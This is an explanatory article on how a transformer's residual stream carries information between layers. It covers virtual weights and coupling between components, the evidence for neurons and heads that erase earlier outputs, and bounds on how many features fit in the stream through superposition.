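# The Residual Stream as a Transformer's Communication Bottleneck, and the Evidence for Neurons That Delete Information from It

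## How the parts of a transformer share one vector

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for each position a probability for every token that could come next. Throughout, the network keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each position. Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer very small transformers. They called this vector the residual stream, and the name is still used.

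The vector's width, *d*, is the number of entries it has. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test case, has a width of 768. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a current open model with a width of 6,656. Layers are connected only through this vector, so anything a later layer uses from an earlier one has to pass through those 768 or 6,656 numbers.

### From a token to a prediction

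If we treat each word as one token for simplicity, the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", an example from Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022), has five positions, each with its own residual stream. Each stream starts as its token's vector from the embedding, a lookup table with one learned vector per token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 adds a second learned vector that depends only on the position. Many newer models apply position information inside the attention layers instead of adding it to the stream.

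Each stream then passes through a stack of blocks, 12 in GPT-2 small and 52 in Muse Glimmer. A block consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which is a simple network with one hidden layer. Only the attention layer moves information between positions, and in these models it moves information only forwards, so the stream at "Tower" cannot depend on the later words "is in". The MLP layer works on each position separately, with the same weights at every position.

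In Nanda's illustration, early layers have combined "Eiffel" and "Tower" and looked up a location, so that the stream at "Tower" contains something like "located in Paris". An attention head in a later layer copies this into the stream at "in". After the last block comes the unembedding, a matrix that turns the final stream into one number per vocabulary token, the logit. GPT-2 has about 50,000 of them per position, Muse Glimmer 202,048. The softmax function makes probabilities out of the logits $\ell$:

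$$p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s}}$$

If all has gone well, " Paris" gets a high one.

### Every layer adds

Write $x$ for the stream at one position as it enters a block. In the arrangement called pre-normalisation, which *OPEN-1B* (2026), the report on a fully documented training run, treats as the standard one, the block makes two updates:

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$$
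$$x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x'))$$

Norm is a rescaling step, explained below. (Attn also needs the streams at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out.) Now number the layers 1, 2, 3 and so on, counting attention and MLP layers alike, and call the output of layer $i$ $\delta_i$ and the embedding $e$. After the first layer the stream is $e + \delta_1$. After the second it is $e + \delta_1 + \delta_2$. After layer $l$ it is

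$$x_l = e + \sum_{i=1}^{l} \delta_i .$$

The stream at any depth is the embedding plus the sum of all earlier outputs. In GPT-2 small, the final stream is the embedding plus 24 layer outputs. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and an MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs. Apart from some constant bias terms, the final stream is therefore the sum of two embedding vectors, 144 head outputs and 36,864 neuron outputs, each a vector of 768 numbers.

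The sum is exact, but its terms are not independent. Layer 9 computes $\delta_9$ from the sum of everything before it, so changing $\delta_2$ will usually change $\delta_9$ too.

Layers in these equations only add to the residual stream, so a vector that layer 2 adds is still a term of the sum at layer 24. Elhage and colleagues write that information persists "unless another layer actively deletes it", and a later layer can delete a vector only by adding its negative.

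Some current models depart from this layout, but mostly in ways that keep the sum intact. *ArchSpace* (2026) compares designs including OLMo 3, which normalises (rescales) a layer's output instead of its input, and Qwen3.5, which replaces three out of every four attention layers with a recurrent substitute called Gated DeltaNet. In both, each layer still adds its result to the stream. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) reviews designs that depart further, some of them already in use at scale. They give up plain addition, so the simple sum above does not describe them. One of these, Attention Residuals, keeps every earlier output separately and lets each layer take its own weighted mixture of them. Another, Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections, carries several streams side by side and mixes them at every layer.

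### Normalisation

Before a layer uses the stream, the network rescales a copy of it to a standard size. The stream itself stays as it was. GPT-2 does this with LayerNorm, which Nanda breaks into four steps: subtract the mean of the entries, divide by their standard deviation, multiply each entry by a learned scale, add a learned constant. Most newer models use the simpler RMSNorm, which drops the first and last steps. In the form given in *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a study of very small bilingual models, it is

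$$\mathrm{Norm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $\gamma$ holds the learned scales, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The denominator is the root mean square of the entries, a measure of their typical size. One more normalisation comes right before the unembedding.

Normalisation mostly preserves the additive picture, although dividing by the size of a vector is not a linear operation. The learned scales and constants are fixed after training, so one can multiply them into the weights of the next layer, and subtracting the mean is also a fixed linear step. That leaves only division by a single number, which is the same for every term in the sum. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leaves normalisation out of its equations for this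 reason, as did the 2021 paper. But that number depends on the whole stream, so if other components add large vectors, an unchanged term reaches the next layer smaller than before. The layer therefore responds to a term's size relative to the whole stream, not to its absolute size.

### What an attention head adds

Let $\hat{x}_i$ be the normalised stream at position $i$. An attention head first computes how much information to take from each position $j \le i$. It multiplies $\hat{x}_i$ by one learned matrix to get a short vector called the query, and multiplies each $\hat{x}_j$ by another to get a key. In GPT-2 small, queries and keys have 64 entries each. The head scores each key by taking its dot product with the query (multiplying matching entries and adding the results) and dividing by $\sqrt{64}$. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one over $j$.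 In the Eiffel Tower example, the weight from "in" to "Tower" would be close to one.

The head then takes a value vector from each position, $W_V \hat{x}_j$, again of 64 entries, averages these vectors with the weights, and maps the average back to full width with an output matrix $W_O$. What it adds to the stream at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \hat{x}_j .$$

The product $W_O W_V$ is the head's value-output matrix. In GPT-2 small it is a 768 by 768 matrix, but the head passes what it reads through a vector of only 64 numbers, so it can read at most 64 independent directions from a stream and write to at most 64. Elhage and colleagues stress that the weights $A$, which determine which positions the head copies from, are separable from the value-output matrix, which determines what the head copies and in what form it arrives. In Muse Glimmer, 32 heads in a layer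 share only two sets of key and value matrices, but each head has its own $W_O$ and therefore its own value-output matrix.

An attention head can put nearly all its weight on its own position instead of earlier ones. It then applies its value-output matrix to that position's residual stream and adds the result back to the same stream.

### What a neuron adds

A neuron in an MLP layer is simpler, because it deals with single directions. A direction here is any vector of width *d*, taken without regard to its length. The neuron has an input weight $w_{\text{in}}$ and an output weight $w_{\text{out}}$, both vectors of that width. It takes the dot product of its input weight with the normalised stream, adds a constant $b$ if the model has one, applies an activation function $f$, and adds that multiple of its output weight to the stream:

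$$a = f(w_{\text{in}} \cdot \hat{x} + b), \qquad x \leftarrow x + a\, w_{\text{out}} .$$

"Reading" a direction means taking this dot product, and "writing" one means adding a multiple of that direction to the stream. The oldest common choice for $f$ is ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed version that multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For moderately negative inputs, GELU dips below zero, to a minimum of about −0.17. With either function, a neuron can push the stream strongly along $w_{\text{out}}$ but only weakly, if at all, in the opposite direction.

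Current models mostly use gated neurons, and these need three vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe one as having a gate weight $w_{\text{gate}}$, a linear input weight $w_{\text{in}}$ and an output weight $w_{\text{out}}$. The multiple of $w_{\text{out}}$ that it adds is

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot \hat{x}) \times (w_{\text{in}} \cdot \hat{x}), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

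Swish, also called SiLU, has much the same shape as GELU. Reports on new models usually group the neurons' weights for each layer into three matrices named gate, up and down. The "up" matrix holds the linear input weights, and the "down" matrix holds the output weights. Muse Glimmer has 19,968 such neurons in each of its 52 layers.

The gate decides roughly whether the neuron acts, and the linear input decides how much and with which sign. In one of Gerstner and Schütze's examples, the gate detects that the next word should be a verb, while the linear input measures how far the stream leans towards the word *review*. When a verb is expected, the activation is positive if the stream already leans towards *review* and negative if it leans away, in which case the neuron subtracts its output weight. A gated neuron can therefore push strongly in both directions, which an ordinary one cannot. Flipping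 the signs of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ together doesn't change what the neuron does, so the sign of $w_{\text{in}}$ has no meaning by itself, but its direction relative to $w_{\text{out}}$ does.

The usual measure of that is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert} .$$

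The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. Their cosine similarity averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. In GPT-2 small, $d$ is 768 and the standard deviation is about 0.036, so a cosine similarity of −0.5 between a neuron's input and output weights is very unlikely to occur by chance.

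The projection of the stream $x$ on a direction $u$ of length one is the number $x \cdot u$, which measures how far $x$ extends along $u$. The vector $(x \cdot u)\,u$ is the part of $x$ that lies along $u$, and subtracting it from $x$ leaves a vector with no component along $u$.

### One neuron in three dimensions

Let the stream have only three entries, $x = (7, 5, 1)$. Their squares add up to 75, so the mean square is 25 and the root mean square is 5. With all learned scales set to 1, the normalised stream is $\hat{x} = (1.4,\ 1,\ 0.2)$.

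For example, a ReLU neuron without a constant might have input weight $w_{\text{in}} = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$, which has length one, and output weight $w_{\text{out}} = (0, 0, 2)$. The projection of the raw stream on the input weight is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 5 = 8.2. The neuron reads the normalised stream, so its input is 8.2 / 5 = 1.64. ReLU leaves this positive value unchanged, and the neuron adds 1.64 × (0, 0, 2) = (0, 0, 3.28) to the stream, which becomes (7, 5, 4.28).

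The neuron's input and output weights are orthogonal here, so its output doesn't change the stream's projection on $w_{\text{in}}$, which is still 8.2. But the stream's root mean square has grown to about 5.55, so the next component that reads the same direction gets 8.2 / 5.55, or about 1.48, instead of 1.64.

A gate changes how much the neuron adds. If the neuron's gate weight is (0, 1, 0), the gate value is 1 before Swish and 0.73 after it. The activation is then 0.73 × 1.64 = 1.20, so the neuron adds (0, 0, 2.40). If the gate weight is reversed to (0, −1, 0), the gate value is −1 before Swish and −0.27 after it, so the neuron adds about (0, 0, −0.88), a smaller amount in the opposite direction.

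If the output weight had been (−0.6, −0.8, 0) instead, the neuron would have reduced what it detected. Elhage and colleagues mention in a footnote that some MLP neurons in trained models are roughly like this, with very negative cosine similarity between their input and output weights. They also mention attention heads that mostly attend to their own position and whose value-output matrix has large negative eigenvalues, so it flips the sign of certain directions. The stream is narrow for the number of components that use it, and the paper suggests that "perhaps because of this" some of them do a kind of "memory management", clearing what other layers wrote.

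The paper's footnote mentions only "hints" of components that delete information, and adds that they may do so only in some cases. The models the paper analyzes have no MLP layers, so its remark about neurons rests on observations from outside those analyses. It remains open whether trained transformers contain components that delete what earlier ones wrote and, if so, whether they do it because the stream is short of room.

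## Who can read what another component wrote

The width of the stream restricts a model only if information has no other route from one layer to the next. The equations above contain no other route, but the software that runs language models appears to keep one. During text generation, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every layer instead of recomputing them for each new token. This key-value cache takes up 136 KB per token in Google's Gemma 3 4B, compared with 5 KB for one stream vector.

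In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the cache contains anything that the stream vectors lack. In six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, they recorded the stream entering each layer, recomputed the keys and values from it, and compared them with the cached ones. They matched bit for bit in every layer with ordinary attention. Each model also generated the same 30 tokens with and without the cache. These results confirm what the equations imply, since a key or value is a fixed function of one position's stream and, for keys, the position's number.

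In 29 of Gemma's 34 layers, attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens. The values in these layers matched exactly, but the keys did not, because they depend on a token's position within the window. The missing information was a position index, not another component's output. Qasim and colleagues leave for later work designs in which several layers share one set of keys and values. In such a model, a late layer can read what the stream contained several layers earlier, so an erasure in between would not affect what it reads.

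The stream vectors at one layer determine all later computation only if every position is included. In another test, Qasim and colleagues ran a small model on a question about the language spoken in France and replaced all the stream vectors at one layer with those from a question about the capital of Australia. Whichever of the 30 layers they chose, the model answered "Canberra", with exactly the probabilities it gives when asked about Australia. Replacing the vector at a single position would not have been enough, because later attention heads also read the other positions.

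The stream's width limits only how much one position can hold at one depth. A prompt of a thousand tokens has a thousand stream vectors, and a head at the last position can read from any of them, so information can stay at an earlier position until a head reads it.

### Virtual weights

Suppose a component adds $Wz$ to the stream, where $W$ is its write matrix and $z$ holds the numbers it has computed. A later component at the same position reads the stream with a matrix $R$. Its input then contains the term

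$$\frac{1}{s}\,R\,W z ,$$

where $s$ is the number by which normalisation divides. Elhage and colleagues call the product $RW$ the virtual weights between the two components. It acts like a direct connection, even if many layers lie in between.

The virtual weight between two neurons is the dot product of the earlier neuron's output weight and the later neuron's input weight. The ReLU neuron in the three-dimensional example had output weight (0, 0, 2) and activation 1.64. If a later neuron has input weight (0, 0.6, 0.8), the virtual weight is 1.6. The earlier neuron then contributes 1.64 × 1.6 = 2.62 to the later neuron's input, or 0.47 after division by the stream's root mean square of 5.55.

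Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, counts about 623 million pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small in which one neuron is in an earlier block than the other. The model has only 124 million parameters, so training cannot set the virtual weights between all these pairs independently. Changing one neuron's output weight changes its connection to every neuron in later blocks.

Elhage and colleagues attribute a "deeply linear structure" to the stream, and John Hewitt asks in his undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* what it is supposed to be linear in. The stream is a plain sum of earlier outputs, but adding a vector $v$ to it at layer 5 does not simply add $v$ to the stream at layer 20, because layers 6 to 20 respond non-linearly to their changed inputs. For example, a ReLU neuron whose input was −1 still outputs 0 if $v$ raises the input by 0.5, but outputs 1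 if $v$ raises it by 2. Hewitt also points out that a network with no residual connections is linear in the same weak sense, since its state is a weighted sum of layer outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on all the others.

This is a good objection to predicting a model's behaviour from the sum. It doesn't touch the sum itself, which remains exact for any given run. A virtual weight is also still meaningful, provided one takes it as a contribution to the later component's input, before the activation function or the softmax. Hewitt accepts that the logits are linear in the last layer, and that adding vectors to the stream often changes behaviour in the intended way, but treats the second as something each method has to demonstrate. (The note goes further and denies that an MLP's output is a linear combination of its neurons' output weights. Its formula normalises that output,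 however, which GPT-2 does not do.)

Whether a neuron has erased an earlier output depends only on the exact sum. One has to run the model to find out how erasing it changes the prediction.

### No preferred axes

Virtual weights stay the same if one rotates the whole stream. Let $Q$ be any rotation of the $d$-dimensional space. Replace every write matrix $W$ by $QW$ and every read matrix $R$ by $RQ^\top$. Since $Q^\top Q$ is the identity,

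$$(RQ^\top)(QW) = RW .$$

A rotation also preserves the length of the stream vector, so normalisation still divides by the same number once its fixed steps are folded into the read matrices. The rotated model makes the same predictions with different numbers in its stream. The stream therefore has no privileged basis, so a single entry of the vector, such as entry 300, need not mean anything on its own.

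In trained models, some coordinates of the residual stream stand out. In GPT-2, for example, entries 138 and 447 typically have far larger values than the others. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate. It rules out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes. Even if training favours some axes, the model's computation does not depend on the choice of axes, and a measure of whether one component can read another's output should not either. The angle between the direction one component writes and the direction another reads is the same whichever axes are used.

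### How strongly two components are coupled

With 64 dimensions each, the twelve heads of one layer in GPT-2 small could just about have separate subspaces, since 12 × 64 = 768. All 144 heads together would need 9,216 dimensions, before counting a single neuron. Some overlap is unavoidable, although superposition, the use of nearly orthogonal directions, can keep much of it small. To measure the overlap between a writer and a reader, Wang uses the coupling coefficient

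$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert} ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Elhage and colleagues had introduced the same quantity for pairs of heads as the composition score. It lies between 0 and 1, and for two neurons it is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the earlier one's output weight and the later one's input weight.

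Take a stream with three dimensions and a reader that multiplies the first entry by 3, ignores the second and keeps the third as it is:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lVert R \rVert = \sqrt{10} .$$

A neuron with output weight (2, 0, 0) gives $RW = (6, 0)$, so $C = 6/(2\sqrt{10}) = 0.95$ and $C^2 = 0.9$. With output weight (0, 0, 2), the reader still receives everything the neuron writes, but $C^2$ is 0.1 because that direction accounts for a tenth of the reader's squared weight. With (0, 2, 0), $C$ is zero. In general, $C^2$ is an average of the squared cosines between the directions the reader reads and those the writer writes, weighted toward the strongest directions.

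The three values of $C^2$ average (0.9 + 0.1 + 0)/3 = 1/3, which is $1/d$. Wang proves that the mean of $C^2$ over random rotations of either component is exactly $1/d$, whatever the two matrices are.

### Channels of one or two dimensions

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that heads of GPT-2 small that earlier studies had shown to interact did not reliably have higher composition scores than random ones. Merullo and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition to split a head's value-output matrix into 64 pieces, each reading one direction and writing one direction, and scored the pieces separately.

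The main example was a prompt such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the sensible continuation is Mary. Head 9.9 (block 9, head 9, both counted from zero) copies a name from the prompt, and four heads in blocks 7 and 8 lower its attention to the repeated name, John. In one of these four, head 8.6, a single piece had a score with head 9.9 that was five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's pieces. The inhibition score is head 9.9's attention to Mary minus its attention to John. Removing the highest-scoring piece from one of the four heads generally reduced the inhibition score by 7–14%, though it made little difference in head 7.3.

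Merullo and colleagues then replaced a head's output with different points along the line that its piece writes. At one end of the line, head 9.9 attended less to the first name in the sentence, and at the other end it attended less to the second, regardless of who was giving the drink. One dimension was therefore enough to carry the message, and its sign determined which name received less attention. Another head, which detects repeated tokens, used two dimensions. They found no such low-dimensional channel for composition through keys.

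The same model uses three dimensions to keep track of the items in a list, and it recalls items less reliably as the list grows. Merullo and colleagues trace part of the problem to crowding in this three-dimensional channel, even though the residual stream has 765 other dimensions. Intervening on the mechanism often raised accuracy by more than 20%.

### A map of every pair

Wang computed $C$ for all eligible pairs of components in seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints. An earlier head can contribute to a later head's keys or queries, which affect where the later head attends, or to its values, which affect what it copies. For each of these three inputs, Wang compared $C^2$ with its distribution under random rotation and counted the head pairs more than two standard deviations above or below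 the chance level.

| Model | Keys: above / below | Queries: above / below | Values: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 medium | 54% / 28% | 62% / 20% | 25% / 58% |
| GPT-2 large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40% / 39% | 48% / 33% | 24% / 57% |
| Pythia-160m | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |
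| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

Averaged over keys, queries and values, 70–89% of each model's head pairs are far from chance, compared with only about 5% in a model with random weights. Values stand out because at least half the pairs in every model are below chance, meaning that the later head's values come from directions more nearly orthogonal to the earlier head's output than random ones would be. Wang calls such pairs avoidant and leaves the reason open. Avoidance could help a model cope with a crowded stream without deleting anything, because an old output has little effect on a head that hardly reads it.

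Avoidance also takes longer to learn. After 1,000 training steps, 61% of key pairs in Pythia-160m were above chance and almost none were below it. The avoidant share of value pairs was 7% at that point, 45% at step 4,000 and 63% at the end of training. In Pythia-2.8B, the avoidant share rose from zero at step 1,000 to 9% at step 4,000 and 50% in the finished model.

Most pairs of neurons have about the cosine similarity that chance predicts, but a small fraction are far outside that range. Among GPT-2 small's 623 million pairs, random directions would produce about 14 with a cosine similarity beyond ±0.2, while the trained model has 140,927. Only 2,066 pairs, about three in a million, are beyond ±0.5, but chance predicts essentially none. These links are real, since the pairs' activations on ordinary text have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

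Some of the strongest couplings span nearly the whole network. In GPT-2 small, the heads of block 0 couple strongly to the heads of blocks 10 and 11 and to the unembedding, while the heads of blocks 1 to 7 mostly couple only weakly to what block 0's heads write. The neurons' coupling to the token embedding grows with depth. The share of neurons coupled above chance exceeds the share coupled below chance by 8 percentage points in block 0 and by 88 in block 11. If the model uses these connections, some of the earliest vectors in the stream have to survive until the end, and deleting them halfway through would do damage.

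Wang checked the map against induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. This copying is measured as the difference in average loss (the negative log probability of the correct token) between a sequence of 128 random tokens and its immediate repeat. An algorithm that groups strongly linked heads put all five of GPT-2 small's main induction heads into one group of 30. Fixing the outputs of those 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of the copying, against a median of 1.9% for random groups matched by layer. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%. So the couplings identify heads that work together, at least for copying.

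### Deleting two dimensions

The map also shows which directions many components share. Wang took the ten directions with the highest total coupling to the heads, embeddings and unembedding, and kept the two that carried the most position information relative to token information. Pythia's weights include no position vectors, so Wang took its position signal from recorded activations. Wang then subtracted the stream's projection onto these two directions before every layer and before the unembedding.

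In six models, this removed 82–96% of the copying, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. The six exclude GPT-Neo because even random deletions removed 60–98% of its copying. The deletion also damaged much more than copying, especially in the Pythia models. It raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 nats in GPT-2 large and by 9.7 in Pythia-2.8B. A nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability, so an increase of 9.7 nats means that the correct token's typical probability fell by a factor of about 16,000.

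Two of the 4,096 dimensions in Pythia-6.9B's residual stream can matter a great deal, while two random ones make almost no difference. The number of dimensions is therefore only a rough guide to how much room a model has in the stream, or how much it would gain by clearing one.

### What a strong coupling leaves open

The map shows which connections the weights permit, and Wang says explicitly that it does not measure how much they are used. In *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) give a reason to take this limitation seriously. They trained a one-layer transformer of width 256 and replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a substitute whose units are easier to interpret. Written out in full, the model's 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder units and logits.

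The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" raised the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever the weight had any effect, it made the prediction worse. Other large weights were useful, such as those from a unit for Chinese text to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. Choosing the weights by size instead worked much worse. A large virtual weight can thus be a by-product of fitting many connections through a narrow stream, and a large $C$ in a bigger model may sometimes be one too.

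The coefficient also has no sign, so multiplying the writer or the reader by −1 leaves $C$ unchanged. Suppose an early head writes along a unit vector $u$, and a later head attends to its own position. Leaving normalisation aside, the later head doubles the component along $u$ if its value-output matrix is $uu^\top$ and removes that component if the matrix is $-uu^\top$. Both versions have the same $C$ with the early head. A head that erases another's output should normally appear among the value pairs above chance, which are 25% of the total in GPT-2 small, but so should a head that strengthens that output or copies it to another position.

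For a pair of neurons, restoring the sign would not be enough to show whether the later neuron erases anything. That depends on the later neuron's output weight, but their coupling $C$ compares only what the earlier neuron writes with what the later one reads.

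## How much a stream of limited width can carry

The memory-management hypothesis makes sense only if space in the stream is scarce, and Elhage and colleagues use a simple count to suggest that it is. A typical MLP layer has four neurons per stream dimension. Halfway through a model with 50 blocks, each with one MLP layer, the earlier MLP layers together have 25 × 4 = 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later ones.

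The same count for GPT-2 small and Muse Glimmer gives somewhat lower ratios:

| Model | Width | Neurons per block | Blocks | Neurons per dimension on each side of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 example | any | 4 × width | 50 | 100 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 3,072 | 12 | 24 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 6,656 | 19,968 | 52 | 78 |

Attention heads add a little to this. The 72 heads in the first half of GPT-2 small each write through a vector of 64 numbers, which adds another six numbers per dimension of the stream. Muse Glimmer's gated neurons each read two directions, so the neurons after the midpoint read 156 directions per dimension.

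The embedding and unembedding also use the stream, but apparently not much of it. The 2021 paper analyzed both matrices with principal component analysis, which finds the orthogonal directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In wide models, a relatively small fraction of the dimensions accounted for most of the variation, and the two matrices shared only some of these dimensions. That leaves most dimensions free for the layers in between, though the paper gives no percentages.

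### Three meanings of bandwidth

Whether 24 or 100 neurons per dimension is too many depends on what the stream is supposed to run out of. "Bandwidth" can mean at least three things:

- **Independent dimensions.** If a reader must recover every number exactly, whatever the other numbers are, a stream of width *d* can carry *d* numbers. A single MLP layer of GPT-2 small, with 3,072 neurons writing to 768 dimensions, already exceeds this.
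- **Nearly orthogonal directions.** If small overlaps are acceptable, the number of available directions grows exponentially with *d*.
- **Features readable at once.** A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". The number of features that can be active together at one position and still be readable is usually smaller than *d*.

Memory management would mostly increase the number of features that can be read at once, because old outputs do harm mainly by interfering with what later components read.

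*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey that distinguishes seven notions of capacity, gives an upper bound in bits on the stream's raw storage. If each of the stream's *d* entries lies between −*R* and *R* and differences smaller than δ are lost, the stream can distinguish at most $(1 + 2R/\delta)^d$ states. With *R* = 1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 5,900 bits for GPT-2 small, while picking one of its 50,000 tokens takes 16. The stream could therefore store much more than the identity of one token, but a neuron reads it only through one or two dot products.

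### How many directions fit

One way to make a random direction is to set each of its *d* entries to $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ by a coin toss. This vector has length one. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of *d* terms, each $1/d$ if the two entries agree and $-1/d$ if they differ. Each term has mean zero and variance $1/d^2$, so the sum has variance $1/d$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. For *d* = 4,096, the dot product typically has a magnitude of about 1/64, or 0.016.

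A cleverer arrangement can't do much better than this. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use a classical result, the Welch–Rankin bound, which says that among *n* unit vectors in *d* dimensions (with *n* > *d*) some pair must overlap by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}} .$$

With a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is again about 0.016. Special arrangements can make every overlap equal to it, whereas some random pairs overlap by several times as much.

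Now require every overlap to stay below some limit ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, the probability that two coin-toss directions overlap by ε or more is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Among *N* directions there are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of bad pairs is at most

$$N(N-1)\,e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2} .$$

If $N = e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$, then $N^2 e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2} = 1$ and the expected number of bad pairs is below one, so some outcome of the coin tosses has no bad pairs. Therefore, at least $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$ directions fit.

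For *d* = 4,096, this bound guarantees 28,000 directions with all overlaps below 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ with all overlaps below 0.2. It is a poor lower bound for narrow streams. For GPT-2 small and ε = 0.1, it gives just 7 directions, although 768 exactly orthogonal ones exist. At ε = 0.24, it guarantees enough for each of the model's 36,864 neurons to have its own output direction. Muse Glimmer, which has about a million neurons, has room for the same with every overlap below 0.1.

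### How many features a reader can tell apart

Suppose *k* features are active at one position, each with value 1 and its own random direction $u_i$ of length one. The stream is the sum of these directions. A component that reads feature *j* along $u_j$ gets

$$u_j \cdot x = 1 + \sum_{i \neq j} u_i \cdot u_j .$$

The 1 is the signal and the sum is interference. Each term of the sum has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, and variances of independent terms add, so the error is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With *k* = 100, this is 10/64, or about 0.16, for *d* = 4,096 and about 0.36 for *d* = 768.

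An error of 0.16 on a signal of 1 is tolerable for a single reader, but it causes many false positives when there are many readers. With a million possible features, suppose each has a reader that counts its feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. An inactive feature crosses that threshold when the error exceeds 3.2 standard deviations, which happens about once in 1,450 cases. Nearly 700 absent features would then look present, alongside the 100 real ones.

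For all *m* readers to be right, even the largest error has to stay below 0.5. The largest of *m* normally distributed errors is about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations, so the requirement is roughly

$$\sqrt{2 \ln m}\,\sqrt{k/d} < \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d > 8k \ln m .$$

For 100 active features out of a million, that means about 11,000 dimensions. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that fewer dimensions suffice if the threshold is raised above 0.5, because inactive features far outnumber active ones and false alarms are therefore the larger risk. Its formula, exact in the limit of large *k*, gives about 6,900 dimensions in this case. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) also derives a width proportional to $k \ln m$.

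The required width is proportional to the number of active features, $k$, but grows only logarithmically with the number of possible features, $m$. Increasing $m$ from one million to twelve million, roughly the number of features researchers identified in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, raises $8k\ln m$ by only 18%.

These estimates assume that the active features are a random selection. If they all interfere in the same direction, the errors add up in full instead of partly cancelling. A hundred overlaps of 1/64 then give an error of 1.56, which is larger than the signal. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that a width of order $k^2 \ln m$ is enough to guarantee accurate linear reading for every possible combination of *k* features, and that no method can do much better. According to Ivanitskiy and colleagues, a stream of width *d* with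 *n* suitably arranged features can handle about $d/\ln n$ active ones in typical cases but only about $\sqrt{d}$ in the worst case. For *d* = 4,096 and a million features, these limits are about 300 and 64, ignoring constants.

A width of order $k \ln(m/k)$ would be enough, even in the worst case, for a more elaborate reader that searches for the smallest set of features that explains the whole stream vector, but a single neuron can't do this search. Garg and colleagues also show that giving a linear reader a constant and an activation function, as a neuron has, doesn't significantly increase the number of features it can read in the worst case.

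Related features tend to occur together in real text, rather than in random or worst-case combinations, and training can adapt their directions to this pattern. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Shi et al., 2026) describes small models in which correlated features overlap in a way that helps reconstruct them. For such features, $\sqrt{k/d}$ overstates the harm from overlap.

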